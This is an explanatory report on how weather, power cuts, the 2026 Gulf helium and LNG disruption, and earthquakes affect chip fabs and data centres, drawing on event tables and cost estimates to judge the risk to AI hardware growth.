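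Slow grid connections already limit data centre construction. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports the IEA's November 2026 finding that planned data centres in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can support. The IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. It names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, and would forecast higher electricity use by data centres without them.

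A high-voltage line takes about twice as long to build as a data centre, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* says it takes three to five times as long. Large transformers, which once arrived within a year, now take two to four years. Norris and colleagues note that some US utilities have reported connection delays of seven to ten years.

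Delays of this length reduce computing far more than the weather does. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks have a capacity of 17 GW as of September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when complete. If a lack of connections and equipment held up a tenth of the remaining 33 GW for one year, the lost computing would equal that from shutting down all 17 GW of existing capacity for 71 days. Even a four-day blackout cuts a site's yearly output by only about 1%.

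The comparison overstates the loss from delay when chips are scarcer than power, as CNAS found in 2026, but a large gap would remain even after a big correction. The gap also explains why a developer might gladly accept cuts. A site that gives up 0.5% of its computing each year would take 200 years to lose the computing it gained by opening one year earlier.

Weather is also one reason for the wait. Engineers design the grid for the hours when it is under most strain, usually during extreme heat or cold. The most expensive upgrades for a new customer are often those needed to supply it during those hours. If a data centre's operator insists on full power even during the worst freeze of the decade, it may have to wait years for a new line, even if the existing one could supply the data centre almost all the time.

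## What have droughts, freezes and floods done to chip supply?

A brief loss of electricity or water can reduce the supply of chips for much longer than the loss lasts, because a fab may need months to resume work. A data centre can usually resume work within a day or so of getting its power back.

### Why a short stoppage ruins months of work

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water because a speck too small to see can break a circuit. Tap water would leave minerals and bacteria behind, so fabs remove almost all impurities. They check purity by measuring the water's electrical resistance, since dissolved salts carry current. *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics* gives the minimum as 18 megaohm-centimetres, a thousand or more times the figure for typical tap water. One fab can use up to 38 million litres a day, as much as a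 city of 300,000 people, according to *Ripple Effects* (2025), a study by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Fabs have no dry way to rinse wafers, unlike data centres, which can switch to dry cooling when water runs short.

Fabs depend just as much on uninterrupted power. If a machine stops partway through a step, the wafer is often beyond repair, as Business Today's *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* explains. An outage also stops the air filters, so dust settles on wafers and machines. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in Austin, Texas, has to recheck its equipment and wafers after even a split-second interruption.

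Few fabs can run everything on backup power. In September 2021, a 20-minute power cut hit an Infineon fab in Dresden. Its generators started but could supply only the essential systems, and many machines went into an emergency stop, according to SemiMedia (2021).

In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut stopped all five production fabs at Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory and Western Digital made flash memory. Two weeks later, some of the fabs were still not back to normal, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of memory. AnandTech's *Western Digital* puts that at around half the company's supply for a quarter, or more than six weeks of output.

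Batteries in the right places can prevent most of this. When the memory maker Nanya lost power for 20 minutes in Taiwan in August 2024, its batteries kept most of the critical equipment running, including the machines that print and etch circuits. Tom's Hardware predicted only minor effects in *Northern Taiwan power outage causes small impact on Micron and Nanya fabs*.

### Four weather shocks compared

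| Event | What stopped | For how long | Output lost | Price effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai floods, late 2011 | Hard-drive and parts factories | About six weeks at Western Digital | Half of Western Digital's shipments for a quarter | Average drive price up by more than a quarter | Well into 2012 |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin | Utilities out for one to two weeks | 71,000 wafers at Samsung, a month's production at NXP | Hard to separate from an existing shortage | Six weeks to four months |
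| Taiwan drought, 2020–21 | No major fab | Drought lasted about nine months | Little or none | None clearly due to the drought | Not needed |
| Spruce Pine flood, September 2024 | Two quartz producers | About two weeks at the larger one | A few weeks' quartz, then reduced output | No lasting rise in wafer prices | Below full capacity in December |

Of the four events, only the Thai floods caused a clear worldwide shortage by themselves. They were the country's worst in 70 years, and output of electronic components fell by more than 65%, according to SEMI. At the time, Thailand assembled around 40% of the world's hard drives. Western Digital shipped about 29 million drives in the last quarter of 2011, down from about 58 million in the quarter before. Its rival Seagate's factories stayed dry, but Seagate couldn't make up the shortfall, partly because the floods had also stopped suppliers of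 motors and other parts to both companies.

On 15 February 2021, during the freeze in Texas, NXP learned that the utility would cut its electricity within hours to help supply the community. It then lost most of its gas and water as well. NXP normally takes a week to shut a fab safely and two weeks to restart it. This time pipes froze and burst, and engineers had to cut a hole in the roof to lower in new heating and cooling coils by crane. Staff then had to test just under 1,000 machines in each fab. According to NXP's *Form 8-K* (2021), the company lost about a month of wafer production and expected to lose about $100 million of revenue, or roughly 5% of a normal quarter's.

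Early forecasts of the damage were much too low. On 19 February, TrendForce's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung’s Texas-Based Line S2 Fab* (2021) reported no damaged wafers and expected Samsung's fab to need at least a week to return to full operation. Samsung later said that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers, costing 300 billion to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). Kim's *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (2021) reports that the fab didn't reach 90% of normal production until 31 March. Infineon's fab had its utilities back within a week, but the company didn't expect normal output for most products until June (Infineon, 2021). It couldn't make up the lost volume because the fab had been running at full capacity before the storm.

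The effect on prices is harder to judge because the world was already short of chips. TrendForce thought the freeze might raise the price of solid-state drives, whose controller chips Samsung made in Austin. It also expected the stoppage to cut world smartphone output by 2% in the second quarter, according to Wccftech's *Samsung’s Austin Chip Plant Outage Will Last Until End-March*. AI was largely unaffected, as the Austin fabs used older processes to make chips for cars, phones and industry. Data Center Dynamics reports that Texas data centres also came through the storm well.

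### Why Spruce Pine did not stop the chip industry

Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in late September 2024. The town's mines supply about 70% of the world's high-quality quartz, according to Lepawsky and Millman's *How climate change and water stress is risking the semiconductor supply chain*. Manufacturers use the quartz to make the crucibles that hold molten silicon while it forms the crystal that chips are made from, because a less pure crucible would contaminate the silicon.

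The chip shortage that many people feared did not happen. Sibelco, the larger of the two producers, restarted after about two weeks. Neither company had returned to full capacity by December, and Lepawsky and Millman warned that some roads and railways might not fully reopen until 2025. Even so, the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year.

Stocks along the supply chain had given manufacturers time. Suppose crucible makers hold three months of quartz, wafer makers hold one month of crucibles and fabs hold two months of wafers. The mines could then close completely for six months before a fab ran out. These stocks offer much less protection against a blackout at the fab, because most of the wafers at risk are already inside it.

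### Stoppages in 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, a power failure at Linde, a gas supplier, halted TSMC's Arizona site for at least several hours. TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers, according to CNews' *Американский завод TSMC отправил в мусор тысячи кремниевых пластин* (2025), which relays reporting by the journalist Tim Culpan. Nobody has published the cause of the power failure, so it isn't evidence of weather damage. But it suggests that a storm could stop a fab by cutting power to a supplier, even if the fab itself kept power.

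The costliest recent stoppage was also unrelated to weather. An explosion in October 2026 shut Intel's Fab 28 in Israel for about two weeks, and Intel expects to lose roughly $600 million of revenue over two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (2026). Four of Intel's fabs in Arizona can run similar processes, but the company can't fully replace the lost chips because server processors were already in short supply and a fab may need months of testing before it can make a product designed for another fab.

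### How a local loss spreads

A missing part can stop the sale of a much more expensive product. If an accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains $3,000 of memory, a memory maker that fails to deliver loses $3,000 in sales, while its customer loses $30,000.

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), the economists Barrot and Sauvagnat studied major US natural disasters over more than three decades. They compared listed companies that had a supplier in an affected county with companies that didn't. A disaster at a supplier reduced its customers' sales growth by two to three percentage points. For every dollar of sales the supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40.

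The losses fell mainly on customers of suppliers that made specialised goods. The study identified these suppliers partly by their research spending and number of patents. Customers that bought standard goods could usually get them elsewhere. The affected customers' other suppliers also lost sales, because a company that can't get one part has less use for the rest.

An accelerator is a highly specialised input because engineers design it for one chipmaker's process, and moving the design to another would take a year or more. The study covers ordinary American companies, though, so its $2.40 figure is not a forecast for AI. AI companies can also outbid most other buyers when a part is scarce. If a fab that serves several industries loses a tenth of its output, makers of cheaper electronics will probably bear more of the loss than Nvidia.

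### How Taiwan's fabs get through a drought

From October 2020 to June 2021, Taiwan had its worst drought in 56 years. Its largest reservoir fell below 12% of capacity, and 97% of fab sites faced water limits, according to an analysis by the financial data company MSCI that SEMI cites. The limits peaked at cuts of 15 to 17% and reduced water use by an average of 8% across 31 sites. TSMC's Taiwanese sites consumed 76 million tonnes of water in 2021, up from 58 million in 2019, according to *Climate change induced water stress and future semiconductor supply chain risk* (Lepawsky, 2024). The company therefore grew through the drought, and the feared cuts in its chip production did not occur.

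A fab may be able to absorb a temporary cut in its fresh water supply by recycling more. Suppose it recycles 80 of every 100 litres it uses and takes in 20 litres of fresh water. If its fresh supply is cut by 15%, it gets 17 litres and has to recycle 83, which may be feasible for a few months. But a fab that already recycles all the water it can has no easy savings left when the government orders a cut.

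Reclaimed water, mostly treated sewage, gives fabs a source that doesn't depend much on rain. TSMC is investing in reclamation plants, but Lepawsky found that, by the company's own projections, the plants would meet at most two-thirds of the daily water needs of its fabs in Taiwan.

Fabs truck in water as a last resort. Taiwanese fabs have trucked it from one river basin to another, according to The Conversation. TSMC used about 130 million tonnes of water in 2024, or about 356,000 tonnes a day. Replacing a tenth of that would take about 1,200 tanker loads a day at 30 tonnes each, so trucks can keep a few critical processes running but can't replace a reservoir.

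The government also protects fabs by cutting the water supply to farms. In 2021 it stopped irrigation on large areas of farmland and compensated the farmers. Farming uses most of Taiwan's water, so a fairly small cut there frees a lot for industry. Lepawsky found that the island's cereal exports had fallen steeply since the drought began, though he didn't test how much of the fall the loss of water caused.

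Taiwan used the same methods in 2026, after its driest autumn and winter in about five decades. By March, the Hsinchu area, where TSMC has its headquarters, and neighbouring Miaoli had received only a tenth of their usual rain over three months. Farmers there got irrigation water for three days, then none for three, which would save up to 30% (Yang and Chung, 2026, *Ministry announces drought-response measures*). Science parks in Hsinchu and Taichung voluntarily cut their water use by 7%. Officials also lowered the water pressure in Hsinchu at night, pumped from emergency wells in Taichung and moved water between reservoirs (Tseng and Lee, 2026, *WRA raises Taichung water alert to green; Hsinchu remains at yellow*).

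TSMC recycled more water and discharged less. It also reportedly closed swimming pools and used disposable tableware in its canteens, which could have saved very little water. When a reservoir important to the Hsinchu science park was less than 22% full, TSMC said it expected no significant effect on its operations, according to 自由財經's *高燦鳴獨家報：台積電用1次性塑膠餐具、關閉泳池 「用水限制」應對史上最乾旱季節*.

Rain arrived just in time. On 12 June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that only a month earlier he had worried that the company might need water trucks, according to VnEconomy's *Ông chủ TSMC “trăn trở” vì ngành bán dẫn Đài Loan*. AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026) reports that he still considered a shortage of talent the bigger problem. On 11 June, the water agency had said that supplies should stay stable through September, with about a month of safe storage in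 the reservoirs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026).

Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said in June that a project to connect the island's reservoirs was nearly complete. But in October a senior official said the pipeline network for moving water between regions would take another two to three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026). Taiwan will probably go through at least one more dry season before the network is finished.

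### What the projections count

Lepawsky projects that at least 40% of existing chip factories will be in river basins with high or extremely high water stress in 2030 and 2040. He matched the locations of about 1,400 factories to a global map of projected water stress. Stress is "high" when people withdraw 40 to 80% of a basin's renewable water supply, and "extremely high" when they withdraw more.

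| Climate scenario | Factories in high or extremely high stress, 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 44% | 44% |
| Business as usual | 44% | 44% |
| Pessimistic | 42% | 40% |

The share is slightly lower in the pessimistic scenario than in the optimistic one, and it hardly changes in ten years. The projection therefore mostly shows that many fabs are in places where people use much of the available water. It shows little about how much climate change will add by 2040.

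The count also gives a small factory the same weight as one of TSMC's largest. In Taiwan, only 19 of 159 factories are in extremely stressed basins, but seven of those 19 are phases of a single large TSMC site, Fab 15. The map also leaves out water that canals, pipes and trucks bring from other basins, which helped Taiwan's fabs get through droughts. Lepawsky acknowledges this and calls the results indicative. The results are more useful for choosing sites. Of six large US fab projects he examined, all but Intel's in Ohio were in highly stressed basins.

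SEMI's study of 140 sites in 89 basins, however, finds that water scarcity affects only 16% of them today, while 76% face high or medium-high flood risk. The two studies don't show that scarcity will rise from 16% to 40%, because they use different measures and cover different sites. SEMI's sites include laboratories and chemical plants, and many belong to companies that chose to take part.

SEMI judges flood risk for a whole basin, as First Street does for a whole data-centre market, so a fab on a hill can get the same score as one beside the river. None of the 140 sites has a high overall risk score, but that score averages several kinds of risk, including bad publicity. A site that scored 5 out of 5 for flooding and 2 for each of five other risks would average 2.5, even if one flood could close it.

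Copper forms most of the wiring inside advanced chips, and mines need water to process the ore. *One-third (32%) of projected US$1 trillion semiconductor supply could be at risk* (2025), by the accountancy firm PwC, estimates that 32% of chip production will rely on copper at risk from drought by 2035, and 58% by 2050 if emissions don't fall. PwC used trade data to trace where the five largest chipmaking countries get their copper, and counted a mine as at risk if it would spend at least 20% of the time in severe drought. A mine in a drought doesn't necessarily close, and some in Chile already use desalinated seawater.

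Even if many mines did close, chipmakers would be among the last customers to run out, because they use so little copper that they could afford a much higher price. A solid copper sheet the size of a 300-millimetre wafer and a hundredth of a millimetre thick, which is a generous allowance for the wafer's wiring, would weigh about 6 grams and cost about 8 cents at $12,000 a tonne. If copper became a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost only $8 a wafer, whereas Samsung's losses in Austin were roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per wafer.

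Chips also use very little copper. A hundred million such wafers would contain about 600 tonnes, while the world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes a year. Packaging uses more copper than the chips do, but even a hundred times as much would be only 0.3% of mine output. PwC's 32% is therefore the share of chip production that uses copper from drought-prone mines, and almost none of that production is likely to be lost. High copper prices would do more harm to data-centre builders, who need tonnes of it for cables and transformers.

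In a stress test cited by SEMI, the credit-rating agency S&P estimates that TSMC's demand for water could double between 2022 and 2030, and that a repeat of the 2021 drought could then leave its output 1 to 10% below forecast. A 10% shortfall would equal about five weeks of production. TSMC could reduce the effect on AI by giving its remaining water to the fabs that make accelerators, provided those fabs weren't in the driest part of Taiwan.

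## What did the 2026 Gulf energy and helium shock do to chip production?

Although war caused this shock rather than weather, it is the best recent test of how chipmakers cope with a large loss of energy and materials, because it cut off about a third of the world's helium and about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar's exports of both were still far below normal in the autumn. The leading chipmakers kept producing, largely because they could outbid other buyers for the remaining supply.

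### How the Gulf's gas and helium stopped

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel struck Iran. Iran immediately declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Qatar, the world's second-largest LNG producer, ships its gas through the strait from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan.

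Press accounts often merge two separate attacks on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that drone strikes shut the complex on 2 March. Two days later the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Missiles then wrecked two of the plant's "trains", the production lines that liquefy gas. These two trains made up about 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, according to Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion*. The National's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026) attributes nearly a fifth of Qatari output to the whole complex, but that figure fits only the damaged trains. The undamaged 83% could restart within weeks of the Strait of Hormuz reopening, while the damaged trains need years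 of repairs.

Helium production stopped too, because Qatar extracts helium from the same gas, by chilling it until almost everything else turns to liquid. Qatar accounts for roughly a third of world helium, with estimates ranging from about 30% in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) to 35% in EPRINC's *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026).

Taiwan depended on Qatar more than most. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that Qatar supplied 33.7% of the island's LNG and about 86% of its helium in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's supply of all rare gases at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. EPRINC's figure of "up to 50%" for Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers is therefore too low and may be out of date.

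### What helium does in a fab

Many of the machines that etch and coat wafers work in a near vacuum, with almost no air to carry heat away. To cool the wafer, they feed a little helium into the gap between it and a chilled plate beneath it. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and doesn't react with the chip. Engineers also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment, because its atoms slip through tiny cracks.

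At Polar Semiconductor's fab near Minneapolis, 40 to 50% of the machines use helium, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Neon could replace helium in some uses but costs far more.

Helium is also hard to store. A transport container can keep it liquid for only about 45 days before it boils off. Stored helium leaks too, at 0.1 to 1% a month depending on the seals. Suppliers keep large reserves in underground salt caverns, but a fab relies mostly on regular deliveries.

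### Taiwan's 11 days of gas

LNG provided nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Qatari gas alone provided about 16%. The island could store only about 11 days' worth of LNG. Both facts caused alarm because chip fabs depend heavily on uninterrupted power.

The 11-day figure applies if no tankers arrive. If only Qatar's third of the deliveries stopped, the gas in full tanks could cover the gap for about 33 days. The real margin was smaller because an operator can't safely empty its tanks, but the government had some weeks to find other cargoes.

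Taiwan's only LNG importer, the state company CPC, bought cargoes from the United States, Australia and other producers, including some that had been on their way to Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that these two countries seem to have cooperated, partly because they wanted Taiwan's chip production to continue. By early April the government had secured enough LNG for April and May. It also asked for a temporary increase in output at a coal-fired power station.

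### What people expected in March

The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their refrigerated equipment and get new sources approved, which could take months. The "two-week clock" in the Tom's Hardware headline referred to this slower problem, but it sounded as if fabs might soon stop.

South Korean chipmakers, which bought 64.7% of their helium from Qatar in 2025, said they had enough for several months. An industry official told The Korea Herald that risks would "rise sharply" after that. Helium prices for immediate delivery had already risen 40 to 100% in some regions, and analysts thought they could rise another 25 to 50% if the disruption lasted two or three months.

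TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, by contrast, said on 16 April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term effect, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS also expected the helium shortage to cause little disruption, and thought AI spending would be safe unless the conflict dragged on.

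The conflict dragged on, and by October spot helium cost three times as much as before the war, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. That was the top of the range analysts had forecast in March. The fears about production at the leading fabs did not come true.

### What TSMC produced

In April, TSMC (2026) forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion. It then reported $40.2 billion, the top of that range, up 33.7% from a year earlier in US dollars and 36.0% in Taiwan dollars.

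The third quarter is a harder test because the disruption had by then probably outlasted many helium stocks. TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That was up 41.2% in US dollars and 50.9% in Taiwan dollars, and above the company's forecast of at most $45.8 billion. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, slipped from 67.7% to 66.4%. TSMC attributed this mainly to the start-up costs of its new 2-nanometre process, not to energy or helium. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of at least $52.3 billion.

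The number of wafers is better evidence of production than revenue, which can rise while production falls if customers pay more for each wafer. The figures below come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), published before the war, and Dolphin Research's *No 'blowout'; just 'ok.' Can TSM still carry the AI narrative?* (2026), an investment commentary. Some are calculated from growth rates that TSMC and Dolphin Research reported.

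| Quarter | Wafers shipped | Revenue | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.09 million | $33.1 billion | $8,100 |
| October–December 2025 | 3.96 million | $33.7 billion | $8,500 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.17 million | $35.9 billion | $8,600 |
| April–June 2026 | 4.34 million | $40.2 billion | $9,300 |

TSMC shipped 9.5% more wafers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the last full quarter before the war. Over the first half of the year, it shipped about 22% more than in the first half of 2025, while its revenue in Taiwan dollars rose by about 36%. Higher shipments accounted for well over half of that revenue growth, and higher revenue per wafer for the rest.

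Output probably rose again in the third quarter. Revenue grew 16% from the previous quarter, and revenue per wafer would have had to grow twice as fast as it did in the second quarter to explain all of that growth.

TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows that revenue in April was just 1% below March's. Year-on-year growth fell from 45.2% in March to 17.5% in April because April 2025 had been an unusually strong month, so the fall is not a sign of the shock.

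TSMC might have grown even faster without the war, but probably not by much, because its 3-nanometre lines were already full. It also got through the severe drought of early 2026 during the same months.

There is less evidence about memory makers. SK Hynix said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" of an effect, but it has good reason to reassure its customers. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported on 31 July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production. Smaller losses could still have gone unnoticed, and they would be hard to separate from the memory shortage the AI boom had already caused.

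### Why the leading fabs kept running

Helium stocks delayed the effect on chip production, and recycling made them last longer. After earlier helium shortages, TSMC expanded its recycling and could recover up to 80 to 90% of its helium, according to Simorre. In South Korea, recycling could cover only about 20% of helium demand, according to an industry official.

Suppose two fabs each use 100 units of helium a month and have 160 units in storage. One recycles 80 units a month and needs 20 fresh ones, so its stock lasts eight months without deliveries. The other recycles 20, needs 80 and runs out after two months. The real gap between Taiwan and South Korea may be smaller, because TSMC's recycling rate may apply only to the helium its equipment captures.

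New supplies then replaced much of what Qatar had provided. US helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began. The gas company Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, planned to send helium from other regions and draw on its underground storage in Europe.

There wasn't enough helium for everyone, so who got it depended largely on price. The chip industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. Of every 100 units the world normally produces, then, chipmakers use about 20, and Qatar supplies 33. Without Qatar, 67 units are left, more than three times what chipmakers need. If chipmakers still buy 20, all other users have to share 47 units instead of 80, a cut of about 40%.

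TSMC can afford to outbid almost anyone for helium because helium is such a small part of its costs. EPRINC's figures imply that the makers of chips, flat screens and optical fibre together use about 31 million cubic metres a year. Even if TSMC used all of that, it would need only about 2 cubic metres per wafer. This would cost $55 at the top of the usual contract range and $164 at three times that price, which is less than 2% of TSMC's average revenue per wafer of about $9,300. The actual share would be lower because TSMC uses far less helium than this calculation assumes.

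### Who bore the cost

Taiwan's government shielded chipmakers from most of the increase in energy costs. Simorre reports that CPC expected to pay about $6.5 billion extra for oil and gas by June or July. In April, CPC raised the price of gas for power stations by almost 42%, which would cost the state electricity company, Taipower, about $315 million a month. The two sums partly overlap because Taipower was paying some of CPC's extra costs. With local elections due in November, the government decided not to pass Taipower's costs on to its customers. It proposed injecting $11 billion of capital into CPC over four years.

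TSMC could have paid much more for electricity. Taipower's extra costs for the whole island were about $945 million a quarter, or about 4% of TSMC's second-quarter net profit of about $22 billion. Public money kept electricity cheap for a very profitable industry, which left CPC and Taipower with less to spend on storage and stronger grids.

The disruption also hurt other importers. US LNG exports in 2026 were about 15 million tonnes higher than the year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026), but that is only about a fifth of what Qatar can normally produce in a year. Some countries had to go without, and by late September prices in Asia and Europe had nearly tripled.

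Helium users with less money than TSMC had a harder time. A University of Chicago laboratory uses helium to cool the magnets in its research machines. A supplier told the laboratory that it would get half of what it had used the year before. The laboratory found a second supplier, which later warned that it too was about to run out. Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers was rationing helium. Small Taiwanese chipmakers, many of which can't recycle helium, had longer waits and lower profit margins.

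People in the industry told Simorre they feared that in a long crisis, manufacturers would put their most valuable customers first and leave makers of cars and consumer electronics short of chips. Marketplace had found no fab closures by November, though a fab can cut production without closing. If the shortage gets worse, AI chips will probably be among the last affected.

### Has the harm only been postponed?

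Forecasts of a quick recovery have failed before. In mid-June, a source told Reuters that Ras Laffan's undamaged plants could be back at full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). That month, the United States and Iran agreed to allow safe passage for 60 days, but tensions rose again and the US reinstated its naval blockade in July.

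Oil shipments through the strait recovered to about 80% of their pre-war level in September, but Qatar's LNG exports reached only 1.6 million tonnes, less than a quarter of normal, and were on track to fall to 0.6 million in October. About a third of September's cargoes went to Kuwait without leaving the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy was still producing very little LNG that month.

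Counts of ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz vary, but all are well below earlier levels. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 US-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 vessels a day in 2025. IBTimes Australia reports about seven a day, compared with 85 before the crisis, but its count relies on tracking signals, which tankers often switch off in the strait.

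On 5 December, Qatar's energy minister, Saad Al Kaabi, said that the two damaged LNG trains would return in mid-2029 at the earliest. The attacks that damaged them also cut Qatar's helium exports by an estimated 14%, or about 5% of world supply. If the repairs take that long, this loss of helium will outlast the closure of the strait. Qatar expects to open the first of several new LNG trains in the first half of 2027, but their gas will also have to be shipped through the strait.

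By December the disruption had lasted nine months. Chipmakers with only a few months' helium can't have kept running on their own stocks alone, so new deliveries must have met much of their demand. But some of those deliveries come from suppliers' cavern reserves, which can also run out. If the reserves run low before Qatar's supply recovers, chipmakers will have to outbid other users for a smaller supply. They should still be able to buy enough, unless governments restrict sales.

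### The new dependence on American helium

Some governments have already restricted helium exports. Russia introduced temporary controls in April, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*. China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, takes as a sign that Beijing expected the supply risks to last. Together the two countries supplied about 9% of Taiwan's helium in 2025, twice the American share.

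The United States filled the gap, and by mid-July it had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026). In 2025 it had supplied only 4.3% of Taiwan's helium.

This leaves Asian chipmakers dependent on another small group of plants. CBS News reports that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and Marketplace puts the state's share of world supply at 20%. If that is a pre-war figure, Wyoming now provides about 30% of the remaining supply, roughly the share Qatar had before the war. A severe freeze or a long power cut there could therefore cause another shortage.

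The US also has less helium in reserve because the government sold its federal stockpile in 2024. In October 2026 the Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. The department wants to secure supplies for American industry, which could conflict with exports to Asia in a worse shortage.

### Why a loss of fabs would be different

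The war cut supplies of materials that several countries sell, but it did not damage the fabs. Purified helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar, though a chipmaker may need months to approve a new source. Power stations can burn American gas instead of Qatari gas. Both gases are standard goods, and Barrot and Sauvagnat found that buyers can usually get such goods elsewhere after a disaster.

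Chipmakers can't buy a replacement for a leading-edge fab so quickly, because a new one takes years to build. TSMC's 2026 results are good evidence that AI chip production can survive losing a major supplier of gas or helium, but they are little guide to what would happen if the factories themselves were lost.

The tankers could also still reach Taiwan. A typhoon that damaged the island's LNG terminals would stop every cargo, wherever it came from, and CPC couldn't solve that by paying more. Taiwan would then have only its 11 days of stored gas, which the government could stretch by rationing electricity and running more coal plants.

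## Could a rare natural disaster halt AI hardware growth for a year or more?

A major earthquake near TSMC's fabs in Taiwan could halt AI hardware growth for a year or more, because it could wreck machines and buildings that take years to replace. A severe solar storm or a volcanic eruption is less likely to stop chip production for that long, though there is little evidence on either. No published study appears to estimate how much AI hardware the world would lose in any of these disasters.

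### What recent earthquakes did to TSMC

An earthquake's magnitude measures its size at the source, while its intensity measures how hard the ground shakes in a given place. Taiwan and Japan both use intensity scales that go up to 7.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Intensity at TSMC's sites | Back to normal | Loss after insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, April 2024 | 7.2 | 5 at Hsinchu, 4 at Taichung and Tainan | Three days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
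| Taiwan, January 2025 | 6.4 | 5 at Tainan, 4 at Taichung | A few days | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) |
| Kumamoto, Japan, July 2026 | 7.1 | Upper 5 | One week | Analyst expected a limited effect |

An earthquake ruins wafers that are partway through a processing step, and engineers then have to recalibrate the machines, which work to within a few nanometres. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, according to Chen's *Latest Update*. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all of TSMC's fabs were back to normal within three days.

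The January 2025 earthquake released about a sixteenth as much energy but cost TSMC more. It was shallow and centered in the hills southeast of Chiayi (Taipei Times, 2025), much closer to the company's Tainan fabs. TSMC reported that it had scrapped some wafers but found no structural damage, and it kept its forecast for the year (*January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake*, 2025).

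TSMC did not say how many wafers the earthquake affected. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites an estimate of up to 20,000. Supply-chain sources quoted by TrendForce estimated that more than 55,000 were damaged at two Tainan fabs. Even the higher figure is about a day and a half of TSMC's total output.

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Yilan in December 2025 adds a little evidence. It led TSMC to evacuate some Hsinchu facilities, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC's facilities hit by earthquake at Hsinchu science park in Taiwan*. The earthquake was about 73 km deep, and early reports mentioned no serious damage to the fabs.

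The Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026 reached intensity 7 in places, but only upper 5 in the town with TSMC's fab (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Japan fab evacuates staff after strong earthquake*, 2026). Operations resumed that evening (Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*), but took a week to return fully to normal (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026). The fab makes older kinds of chips, so the stoppage hardly affected AI.

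### What a stronger earthquake could do

None of these earthquakes is known to have shaken a TSMC fab at intensity 6 or 7. Shaking that strong could topple machines, crack their quartz parts and break pipes that carry flammable gases. It could also cut off water and power for longer than the repairs inside the fab would take.

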